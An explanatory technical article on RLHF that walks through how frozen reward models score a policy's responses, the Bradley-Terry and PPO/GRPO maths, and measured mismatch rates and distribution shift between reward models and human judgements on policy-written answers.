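# When a reward model misjudges its policy's responses: mismatch, noisy supervision and data filtering in RLHF

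## How a reward model guides a policy model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can specify, such as helpfulness and tact. The *policy model*, or policy, is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *reward model* learns from people's comparisons of responses and then gives any response a numerical score. These scores substitute for human judgement during reinforcement learning.

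The standard RLHF recipe comes from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on web text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it alongside supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF is used for the remaining tasks, where the score has to come from a model of what people prefer.

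Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The policy writes two answers. The short one removes duplicates, sorts the list and returns the second number from the end, which is correct. The long one has a friendly introduction and a comment on every line, but it doesn't remove duplicates, so for the list 3, 5, 5 it returns 5 instead of 3. The reward model gives the short answer a score of 1.0 and the long answer a score of 2.0. In the next update, the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make the long answer more likely and the short one less likely, without running the code in either. Because the same parameters produce every answer, the change can carry over to other programming questions.

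### What each stage trains on

RLHF begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train a pretrained model to reproduce good answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The resulting *starting policy* can already follow instructions reasonably well.

The next step is reward modelling. The starting policy writes several responses to each prompt, and people say which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine responses at a time, since ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs. Each pair, labelled with the preferred response, is one item of *preference data*. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of a distribution over the next token.

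In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy. The dataset for this stage contains only prompts. Ouyang and colleagues describe theirs as having no human labels. The table compares their datasets with those Zhang, Shen and colleagues used to train a code-writing model in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2025).

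| Stage | One item of data | Source of the response | Size in Ouyang and colleagues | Size in Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A prompt and a good answer | Human labellers, or an existing collection of answers | about 13,000 prompts | 130,000 examples |
| Reward modelling | A prompt, two responses and a preference label | Mostly the starting policy | 33,000 prompts | 7,000 prompts |
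| Reinforcement learning | A prompt | The current policy, during training | 31,000 prompts | 3,000 prompts |

The three datasets can share prompts even though their contents differ. Zhang and colleagues drew all three from the same pool of 130,000 examples. For a harder set of 1,000 competition problems, they trained the reward model on responses to 400 of the prompts and then ran reinforcement learning on all 1,000. During reinforcement learning, a reward model may therefore score responses to prompts from its own training data, but the responses are new. Each is an *on-policy response*, one that the policy has just sampled in its current state.

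This limits how much developers can clean the data before training. They can delete prompts, but not bad responses, because the policy writes those during training and may respond differently to the same prompt the next time. In *It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), for example, the reinforcement learning data consisted of questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the policies supplied the answers.

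### From preferences to scores

People's labels say which of two responses is better, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that an item wins a comparison with probability equal to its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as $e^r$, where $r$ is a score that may be any number, the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ becomes

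$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_1) - r_\theta(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $r_\theta(x, y)$ is the score that a reward model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95.

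Training looks for the parameters under which the labels that people actually gave are most probable. In practice it minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the preference data, $y_w$ is the response that people preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. If the preferred response leads by one point, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss before averaging. If it trails by one point, the pair adds 1.31. Had the two Python functions been in the preference data with the correct label, they would have been a pair of this costly kind, and training would have pushed their scores towards the right order. But the policy wrote them after the reward model had finished learning.

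The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A score of 2.0 is therefore informative only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, so they shifted the scores to make their labellers' demonstrations average zero.

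### From scores to updates

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy whose responses score well without straying too far from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the starting policy. The objective is

$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\mathrm{RL}},\; y \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Here $\phi$ denotes the policy's parameters, $D_{\mathrm{RL}}$ the set of prompts, $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution differs from another. The second term is the *KL penalty*, and $\beta$ sets its strength. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely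 as it was under the reference policy loses 0.23 points.

The penalty is meant to keep the policy near the kind of response that the reward model learned from, and so limit overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. It does not correct a wrong ranking. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the reference odds between two responses by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their scores. Of the two Python functions, the faulty one scores one point higher, so this policy raises its odds by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A stronger penalty reduces the effect of the scores on the policy, whether they are right or wrong.

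To climb towards this maximum, training follows the policy gradient. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it in the compact form

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\phi}\big[A(x, y)\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\big], \qquad A(x, y) = r'(x, y) - V(x).$$

Here $J$ is the objective above, and $\nabla_\phi$ gives the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest, so $\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes response $y$ more likely. The score after the KL penalty is $r'$, and $V(x)$ is the policy's expected value of $r'$ on that prompt. Subtracting $V(x)$ from $r'$ gives the *advantage* $A$. The update makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage scales the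 step.

Suppose a toy policy can write only the two functions from the Python example, each with probability 0.5, and has one adjustable number for each. At the first update it still equals the reference policy, so the penalty is zero. The long, faulty function scored 2.0 and the short, correct one scored 1.0, so the expected score is 1.5 and their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, respectively. One gradient step of size 1 raises the probability of the faulty function from 0.50 to 0.62. The average score rises from 1.5 to 1.62, and the share of correct code falls from 50% to 38%.

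The correct function became less likely because its score was below the policy's expected score. If the policy's only other answer had scored 0, the expected score would have been 0.5, and the correct function's score of 1.0 would have given it an advantage of +0.5. Subtracting the expected score also removes any constant that the reward model adds to the scores of all responses to a prompt. The reward model can therefore score every response to a prompt far too high without harming training on that prompt, as long as the order of the scores and the gaps between them are right.

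### PPO and GRPO

For a real language model, nobody can compute the expected score exactly, and a single large step can wreck the policy. Algorithms differ mainly in how they handle these two difficulties. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, samples a batch of responses from the current policy and takes several gradient steps on it. At each step, it computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when the batch was sampled. Once this ratio has moved past a set limit, say 20%, in the direction the advantage favours, PPO removes the incentive to push it further. PPO also trains an additional network, the critic, alongside the policy to estimate expected scores. The critic also helps to spread the single score of a finished response over its tokens.

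Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set it out, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_G}{\sigma_G},$$

where $R_i$ is its score, $\mu_G$ is the mean score of the group and $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Every token in the response receives this same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of a change. The KL penalty moves out of the reward and becomes a separate term, which many implementations drop by setting $\beta$ to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

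Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. In a group of the two Python functions, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If the scores were 1.51 and 1.49, the advantages would be the same, which means that in a group of two, a near-tie moves the policy as much as a clear win. If all the scores in a group are identical, every advantage is zero, as *NGRPO* (2025) notes, so the scores on that prompt have no effect on the policy.

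### The reward model stays fixed while the policy moves

PPO-based RLHF uses four networks. According to Shen and colleagues, the policy and the critic change during reinforcement learning, while the reward model and the reference policy stay fixed. The reward model is frozen mainly because updating it throughout training is impractical. Ackermann and colleagues observe that new human comparisons of the current policy's responses are slow and expensive to collect, and that retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation even without new labels.

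The reward model stays fixed inside the PPO loop, but developers may reuse or update it in later rounds, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they could collect new comparisons on their best current policy, train a new reward model on them and then train a new policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that production systems rarely use only a single pass. Within one round, many policy updates can use the same frozen reward model. Lu and colleagues ran 200 PPO steps with a batch size of 32, which comes to 6,400 scored responses if each batch held 32 responses.

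The faulty Python function therefore scores 2.0 every time the policy writes it. Its advantage still changes, because the policy's average score changes. After the first update in the toy example, the expected score is 1.62, so the faulty function's advantage shrinks to +0.38 and the correct function's falls to −0.62, if the KL penalty is small enough to ignore. With further updates, the policy writes the correct function less and less often. Across thousands of prompts, such updates change what the policy writes, so late in training the reward model may be scoring responses unlike those it learned from, a difference called distribution shift.

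## How often reward models misjudge a policy's own responses

A frozen reward model can score thousands of new responses in one round of training, and nobody checks those scores as they come in. To estimate how many are wrong, researchers have to compare the reward model with something else. "Discrepancy" can refer to three such comparisons, only one of which measures the errors that enter training.

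### Three meanings of "discrepancy"

To measure a reward model's accuracy, developers hold back part of the preference data and count how often the model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. *Test error* is the share of pairs it gets wrong. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes accuracy as the primary measure of reward models in RLHF, but disputes the common assumption that every reward error does harm. The test pairs usually come from the same collection as the training pairs, and their responses may be quite unlike what a particular policy writes.

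*Mismatch* compares the reward model with human judges on responses that policies have written. Let $h$ be $+1$ if the judge prefers $y_1$ and $-1$ if the judge prefers $y_2$. The *mismatch rate* is then

$$M = \Pr\big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r_\theta(x, y_1) - r_\theta(x, y_2)\big) \neq h(x, y_1, y_2)\big],$$

and the match rate is $1 - M$. Random scores would give a mismatch rate of 50%, so a rate of 40% is only ten points better than guessing.

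*Score-probability disagreement* occurs when the responses the policy is most likely to write are not the ones the reward model scores highest. This comparison involves no human judgement, so disagreement is not in itself an error.

Suppose the policy writes the faulty Python function 80% of the time and the correct one 20% of the time, while a good reward model scores the correct function 2.0 and the faulty one 1.0. The probabilities and the scores rank the two functions in opposite orders, and the policy learns from this disagreement. The expected score is 1.2, so the correct function has an advantage of +0.8 and training makes it more likely. Once the policy writes the correct function 80% of the time, the two rankings agree and the advantage has shrunk to +0.2. The advantage reaches zero when the policy always writes the correct function.

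The same argument works with a KL penalty. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x, y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and substituting into the penalised score gives

$$r'(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log Z(x).$$

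The right-hand side doesn't depend on $y$, so every response to the prompt has the same penalised score. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the policy stops changing. A policy that agreed this completely with its reward model at the start would learn nothing from it. Agreement also doesn't prove quality, since a policy and a reward model can both favour the faulty function. A conflict score, which measures this kind of disagreement, can at most flag responses worth checking.

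The terms are easy to confuse in the best-known study of the subject. Lu and colleagues distinguish discrepancies between the reward model and the policy from the more familiar discrepancies between reward models and human values. But their central measurement is a mismatch rate, because it compares reward scores with human preferences on responses that policies wrote.

### The 2024 Stack Exchange experiment

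Lu and colleagues worked with LLaMA2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. They followed StackLLaMA, a public recipe for training a model to answer Stack Exchange questions, and varied the amount of training data to produce ten policies and ten reward models of different quality. They fine-tuned nine policies on between 50 and 10,000 example answers and left the tenth without fine-tuning. They trained nine reward models on between 50 and 100,000 preference pairs, and gave the tenth a randomly initialised final layer.

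The researchers paired every policy with every reward model and ran PPO on each of the 100 pairings. GPT-4 graded the policies' answers to 1,000 test questions on a ten-point scale, before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers measured the reward models' quality by their accuracy on test pairs.

Better policies and better reward models generally led to better final models, but past a certain point, improving either one brought no further gain. The researchers called this saturation and suspected that noisy rewards caused it. Other possible causes include reward models that give a policy's responses nearly identical scores.

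The researchers first ruled out a simpler explanation. Each training stage had its own set of questions, so a model might have done well on one set and badly on another. They tested five policies and five reward models on questions from the other stages. On the reinforcement learning questions, the policies kept 96% of the quality they had shown on the fine-tuning questions. The reward models separated better answers from worse ones about as well on the new questions as on their own test set. But those answers came from the dataset, so the check didn't show whether the reward models could judge answers that a policy had written.

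The researchers sampled 1,000 reinforcement learning questions and had the policies ranked first and fifth answer each one. If the ranking follows the amount of training data, these policies were trained on 10,000 and 800 examples. Annotators with expertise in computer science chose the better answer in each pair, using tools such as search engines and without knowing which policy had written which answer. The top-ranked reward model scored the same answers. In about 40% of the pairs, it gave the higher score to the answer that the annotators had rejected. Repeating the training without the questions that produced mismatches improved the final model.

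Lu and colleagues give three figures for this result. In the text of the experiment, they report a mismatch rate of "approximately 40%". In an appendix, they report a match rate of 60.5%, which means a mismatch rate of 39.5% and agrees with the first figure after rounding. In the abstract, which they also used for the paper's listing at the machine learning conference ICML, they give 35%, and they don't explain the difference. The appendix figure is the most precise and fits the description of the experiment.

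### How much worse than on ordinary test pairs?

A mismatch rate of 39.5% would be alarming if the reward model made few mistakes elsewhere. The same appendix gives the reward model's test result in a table covering three sizes of LLaMA2, but two column headings appear to be swapped. The 7B entry is 66.1 under "PM performance" (policy model) and 5.24 under "RM performance" (reward model). A policy can't score 66.1 on a ten-point scale, and a reward model with 5.24% accuracy would be wrong on nearly every pair. Both numbers are plausible if the reward model's accuracy is 66.1% and the policy's score is 5.24 out of ten.

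Other results for similar models support this reading. In *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured an accuracy of 67.3% for the official StackLLaMA reward model on Stack Exchange pairs. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained their own reward model from Llama-7B on Stack Exchange data and reached 70%. The table below has the headings exchanged.

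| Base model | Policy's grade out of 10 | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Match rate on policies' answers | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.24 | 66.1% | 60.5% | 5.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 5.30 | 66.9% | 60.7% | 6.2 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 5.35 | 67.6% | 60.4% | 7.2 |

For the 7B models, the reward model's accuracy fell from 66.1% on ordinary test pairs to 60.5% on the policies' answers. The mismatch rate on those answers, 39.5%, is therefore only 5.6 points above the 33.9% error rate the reward model already had on ordinary pairs. The drop still matters because guessing would be right half the time, and the reward model's lead over guessing fell by about a third, from 16.1 points to 10.5.

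The size of the drop is uncertain. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the match rate is $\sqrt{0.605 \times 0.395 / 1000}$, or about 1.5 points, so the 95% interval is 57.5% to 63.5%. The error in the test accuracy is much smaller if that figure comes from the full test split of 20,000 pairs. Combining the two errors gives a 95% interval for the drop of 2.5 to 8.7 points. If the abstract's mismatch rate of 35% were correct, the match rate would be 65% and the drop only 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

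Even an exact difference between the two figures wouldn't isolate the effect of having a policy write the answers, because the figures rest on different kinds of label. According to the recipe's documentation, Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, the preference labels come from the scores that Stack Exchange users gave to answers, not from side-by-side comparisons. Votes may reflect how early an answer appeared or how many people saw it, as well as how good it was. The reward model therefore learned to predict votes but was then tested against annotators who chose the better answer. Some of the drop might have appeared even if those annotators had only relabelled the test pairs.

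The pairs may also differ in difficulty. Shen, Chen and colleagues found that reward scores were noisier among responses of similar quality, and they warned that easy pairs inflate accuracy. They also built a harder test that paired each question's own answer with the answer to a similar question. No policy wrote the answers in either set, yet the StackLLaMA reward model scored the right answer higher only 50.1% of the time on the harder pairs, against 67.3% on the ordinary ones.

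A reward model can match human labels less often just because the responses it compares are closer in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that knows every response's true score will agree with a single person's label 73% of the time when one response leads by a full point, but only 62% of the time when the lead is half a point. The match rate falls by 11 percentage points even though the reward model makes no mistakes. Two policies fine-tuned from the same base model may well write answers that are closer in quality than two Stack Exchange answers with different vote totals.

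This comparison also differs from actual training because its pairs came from two policies, whereas reinforcement learning compares responses from one. Two policies may consistently differ, for example in answer length, and Singhal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between length and score for their Stack Exchange reward model. A reward model that scores longer answers higher will get many pairs right merely because of length if the better policy writes longer answers, and will produce many mismatches if that policy writes shorter ones. The mismatch rate within one policy could therefore be higher or lower than 39.5%. It could also change during training, since the human comparison used policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

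### Whether larger models reduce the mismatch

The match rate was almost the same at all three model sizes: 60.5% at 7B, 60.7% at 13B and 60.4% at 70B. Lu and colleagues concluded that scaling up doesn't remove the problem, but the numbers are too imprecise to support that. Accuracy on test pairs rose by only 1.5 points between 7B and 70B, so there was little reason to expect a much larger rise in the match rate. The difference between two match rates, each from a separate sample of 1,000 pairs, has a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 points, so an improvement of 1.5 points could easily go undetected.

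The paper also doesn't make clear what changed from one row to the next. The researchers describe the scaling test as a reanalysis of the earlier data, but they trained both policies and reward models at each size. New policies would have written new answers for people to judge, and the paper doesn't mention a second round of annotation. If only the reward model changed, the table shows how larger reward models judge the 7B policies' answers, not those of larger policies. Shen, Chen and colleagues did find that larger reward models held up better against deliberately altered responses, although their largest had only 7 billion parameters.

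### Human agreement as a ceiling

A reward model can't match every human label, because people disagree. Most reward modelling assumes that one annotator's label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population (*How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025). If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, about 20% of labels will favour B. A reward model does best by siding with the majority, which matches about 80% of the labels.

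Two people drawn at random will agree less often than that. They agree if both prefer A or both prefer B, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. More generally, if a share $p$ of people prefer the more popular response, the rate of agreement between two people is

$$a = p^2 + (1 - p)^2,$$

and $p$ is never smaller than $a$. So the rate at which people agree with one another is not a strict ceiling for a reward model. If every pair divided people equally, the true ceiling would be $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}\big)$. If some pairs are clear and others are close calls, as they are in practice, the ceiling lies between $a$ and that value.

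Ouyang and colleagues' labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%. Better instructions can increase agreement. Three annotators labelled each example for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a set of tests for reward models that judge answers about images. The share of their comparisons that did not conflict rose from 63% to 75% after the researchers improved the instructions.

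People's own preferences also vary over time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat earlier comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When the original preference was slight, they preferred the same response in 17 of 29 comparisons (58.6%). The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on the overall rate, and participants could also change their answer to "about the same", so a changed answer was not necessarily a reversal. Still, the result suggests that many labels on close pairs could have been different on another day.

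Lu and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed, so the highest match rate a reward model could have reached in their experiment is unknown. If annotators split 80–20 on every pair, that maximum would be 80%. A reward model that agreed with the majority on a share $q$ of the pairs would then have a match rate of $0.8q + 0.2(1 - q)$. Setting this equal to the observed 0.605 gives $q = 0.675$. On that assumption, the reward model disagreed with the majority on about a third of the pairs, compared with the 39.5% on which it disagreed with the recorded labels. If the researchers combined several judgements of each pair, the labels would be less noisy and the correction smaller.

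Human disagreement can account for part of the mismatch, but a 60.5% match rate is still well below any of these ceilings. Disagreement also lowers accuracy on ordinary test pairs, so it helps explain the 5.6-point drop only if people found the policies' answers harder to tell apart, or if the annotators' choices were noisier than the votes.

### Measurements on newer models

Newer and much larger models can do better than 66% on fixed test pairs. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) used Llama-3.1-405B, a 2024 Meta model with 405 billion parameters, to score responses directly. The scores agreed with human preferences on 79% of summary pairs, 74% of pairs compared for helpfulness and 82% of pairs compared for harmlessness. The datasets differ from Stack Exchange, so the improvement isn't due to the model alone. These accuracies were also measured on existing pairs, so they don't show how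 well the model would judge the responses of a policy it was helping to train.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compared the two kinds of pair directly. For 500 prompts, the researchers took existing responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and sampled ten new responses per prompt from a single policy. Instead of human judges, they used ArmoRM to label both kinds of pair. ArmoRM served as a *gold reward model*, a stronger reward model whose preferences they treated as correct. Using the same labeller for both removes the difference in labels that complicates the Stack Exchange result.

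The policy was a fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs agreed with ArmoRM on 76.2% of other UltraFeedback pairs, but on only 58.7% of pairs the policy had written. This drop of 17.5 percentage points is about three times as large as the one in the Stack Exchange study. Three variations of the experiment, with a smaller policy, different fine-tuning data or another gold model, produced drops of 14 to 19 points.

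The researchers also trained a reward model entirely on pairs of the policy's responses, again labeled by ArmoRM. It was 66.0% accurate on the policy's responses, so changing the source of the training pairs recovered 7.3 of the 17.5 points. The other 10.2 points remained even though the reward model had been trained on the same kind of response it was judging. The most likely reason is that ten answers from one policy tend to be close in quality and are hard to rank. Disagreement between people can't be the reason, because ArmoRM supplied all the labels.

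Publicly available reward models did better on the policies' responses, but they also lost accuracy. The researchers tested four of them on six policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on a policy's own responses, lowest to highest of six policies |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 80.2% | 70.0–73.6% |
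| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 83.8% | 70.0–76.3% |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 86.0% | 70.5–75.6% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 80.0% | 63.9–67.6% |

The drop was between 7 and 16 points, depending on the reward model and the policy, and the rate of disagreement with ArmoRM on the policies' responses was between 24% and 36%. The two reward models built on Gemma, a family of open models from Google, scored almost the same on UltraFeedback, at 80.2% and 80.0%, so those figures gave developers no reason to choose one over the other. On the policies' responses, however, GRM-Gemma-2-2B was ahead by 4 to 8 points every time.

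These rates measure how often two reward models disagree, not how often a reward model disagrees with people. Reward models can learn the same mistakes, especially if they share training data, and then agree where people would disagree with both. The rate also depends heavily on which two models are compared. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), one reward model agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of 5,000 pairs. People agree with one another far less often than that, so the remaining 4.8% can't be read as the rate of mismatch with human judgement. The comparison between UltraFeedback pairs and a policy's own responses is more informative, because both use the same gold model.

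## Out-of-distribution responses and why reward models fail on them

Reward models judge a policy's own responses less accurately than the pairs in a public dataset. A common explanation, which accounts for some of these errors, is distribution shift. The reward model has to score *out-of-distribution responses*, which are of a kind that was rare or absent in its training data. But a reward model can also misjudge familiar responses and score unfamiliar ones correctly.

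### Prompt shift and response shift

A reward model scores a response together with its prompt, so what matters is the joint distribution of the two. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, compare the distribution of the reward model's training data with the one the current policy produces. In slightly different notation, these are

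$$D_{\text{train}}(x, y) = \rho_{\text{RM}}(x)\,\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x), \qquad D_\phi(x, y) = \rho_{\text{RL}}(x)\,\pi_\phi(y \mid x).$$

Here $\rho_{\text{RM}}$ is the distribution of prompts in the preference data, and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the policy, or mixture of policies, that wrote the responses. In reinforcement learning, the prompts come from $\rho_{\text{RL}}$ and the responses from the current policy $\pi_\phi$. *Prompt shift* is a difference between $\rho_{\text{RM}}$ and $\rho_{\text{RL}}$. *Response shift* is a difference between $\pi_{\text{data}}$ and $\pi_\phi$ on the same prompt.

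If a reward model was trained on questions about Python, there is prompt shift when it has to score answers about tax law, and response shift when the questions are still about Python but the policy's answers have become three times as long. Response shift can exist before reinforcement learning begins. In the Stack Exchange experiment, people wrote the answers in the preference data, while language models wrote the answers that the reward model had to score. For InstructGPT, the starting policy wrote most of the responses in the preference data, so response shift was small at first and could grow with each update.

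A prompt can be new to a reward model and still come from its training distribution. Of Zhang and colleagues' 1,000 competition problems, 600 were new to the reward model. If the researchers chose the other 400 at random, the 600 came from the same distribution as those 400.

Both kinds of shift can reduce accuracy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reward models for reasoning tasks, reports that many reward models do worse when the questions change in subject or difficulty, and when the responses format their reasoning differently. The problem is especially common in reward models that output only a score, without writing a critique first.

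It can be hard to tell which shift is responsible. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe for language models, used a public reward model to score the preferred and rejected responses in several datasets. The average gap between the two was largest in HelpSteer3, but the same reward model had trouble scoring responses to HelpSteer3 prompts consistently during reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to the dataset's broad and complex instructions. But the instructions were the same in both tests, so they can't be the whole explanation. The policy's responses may have differed in kind from those in the dataset, or they may have been closer to one another in quality.

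Tang and colleagues also work out how much a shift can magnify a reward model's errors. Let $e(x, y)$ be the reward model's score minus the true score, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error on the current policy's responses equals a weighted average over the training distribution, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives a limit:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\phi}[e]\big| = \left|\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\!\left[\frac{D_\phi}{D_{\text{train}}}\, e\right]\right| \le C \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[e^2]}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\phi}{D_{\text{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]}.$$

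The factor $C$ is 1 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. It is at most the product of two similar factors, one for the prompts and one for the responses. The response factor depends on the prompt where the policy has changed most, so a large change on a single prompt makes this factor large.

Suppose a reward model scores every response to a prompt correctly except one, which it overrates by 1 point. If that response makes up 0.1% of the training distribution, the reward model's root-mean-square error on that distribution is 0.03. If the policy produces the response half the time, the average error rises to 0.5, even though the reward model hasn't changed. $C$ is then 15.8, and the average error is almost exactly at the limit.

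For real language models, the limit is usually too loose to be informative. If each token of a 200-token response becomes 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times more likely. Ratios of that size can make $C$ enormous, while the average error can't exceed 1 on this scale. The limit also applies to the average error rather than to the ranking of responses, so it counts overrating every response by the same amount as an error, even though this doesn't harm training.

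### Why more data may not help

Ackermann and colleagues argue in four steps that even a large amount of preference data may not solve the problem if it all comes from the starting policy.

1. Training looks for the reward model parameters with the lowest average loss on pairs of the starting policy's responses. With unlimited data it finds them. Call them $\theta^\circ$.
2. Later in training, the reward model has to score the current policy's responses. The parameters with the lowest average loss on pairs of those responses are $\theta^*$.
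3. No setting of the parameters reproduces human preferences on every possible response, so even the best fit has errors somewhere.
4. Rare pairs contribute little to an average loss, so the best fit tolerates larger errors on responses that the policy seldom writes. When the policy changes, the best compromise generally changes too, and $\theta^\circ$ is no longer the same as $\theta^*$.

It follows that

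$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_\phi}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\pi_\phi}(\theta^*),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_\phi}$ is the average loss on pairs written by the current policy. Collecting more pairs from the starting policy only brings the reward model closer to $\theta^\circ$. The researchers conclude that RLHF may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited preference data and unlimited training.

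The inequality is true by definition, because $\theta^*$ has the lowest possible loss on those pairs. The argument needs the left side to be strictly larger, which requires the third step. If some parameters did reproduce human preferences everywhere, they would have the lowest loss under every policy. Responses from the starting policy would also be enough to find them, since a language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes a corresponding point about an ideal reward model, which could learn the correct reward function, if only as a lookup table, given enough capacity and infinite data from the right distribution.

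Ackermann and colleagues assume the third step rather than prove it, but it is plausible even for very large networks. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a reward model that gives each response a single score can't match all three preferences. But the argument doesn't show how large the resulting errors are, and they may be small for a flexible reward model.

A toy example shows how the errors arise. Suppose people judge answers to a prompt only by their length, and the ideal is 300 words. The reward model has one parameter, $w$, and gives an answer of $n$ hundred words the score $wn$, so it can reward longer answers or shorter ones but can't represent an ideal length. The starting policy writes 100-word and 200-word answers 49.5% of the time each, and 400-word and 500-word answers 0.5% of the time each. With unlimited pairs labelled according to the Bradley-Terry model, the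 best-fitting value of $w$ is about 1.16.

| Length in words | True score | Best fit to the starting policy | Best fit to a later policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| 500 | 0 | 5.8 | −5.8 |

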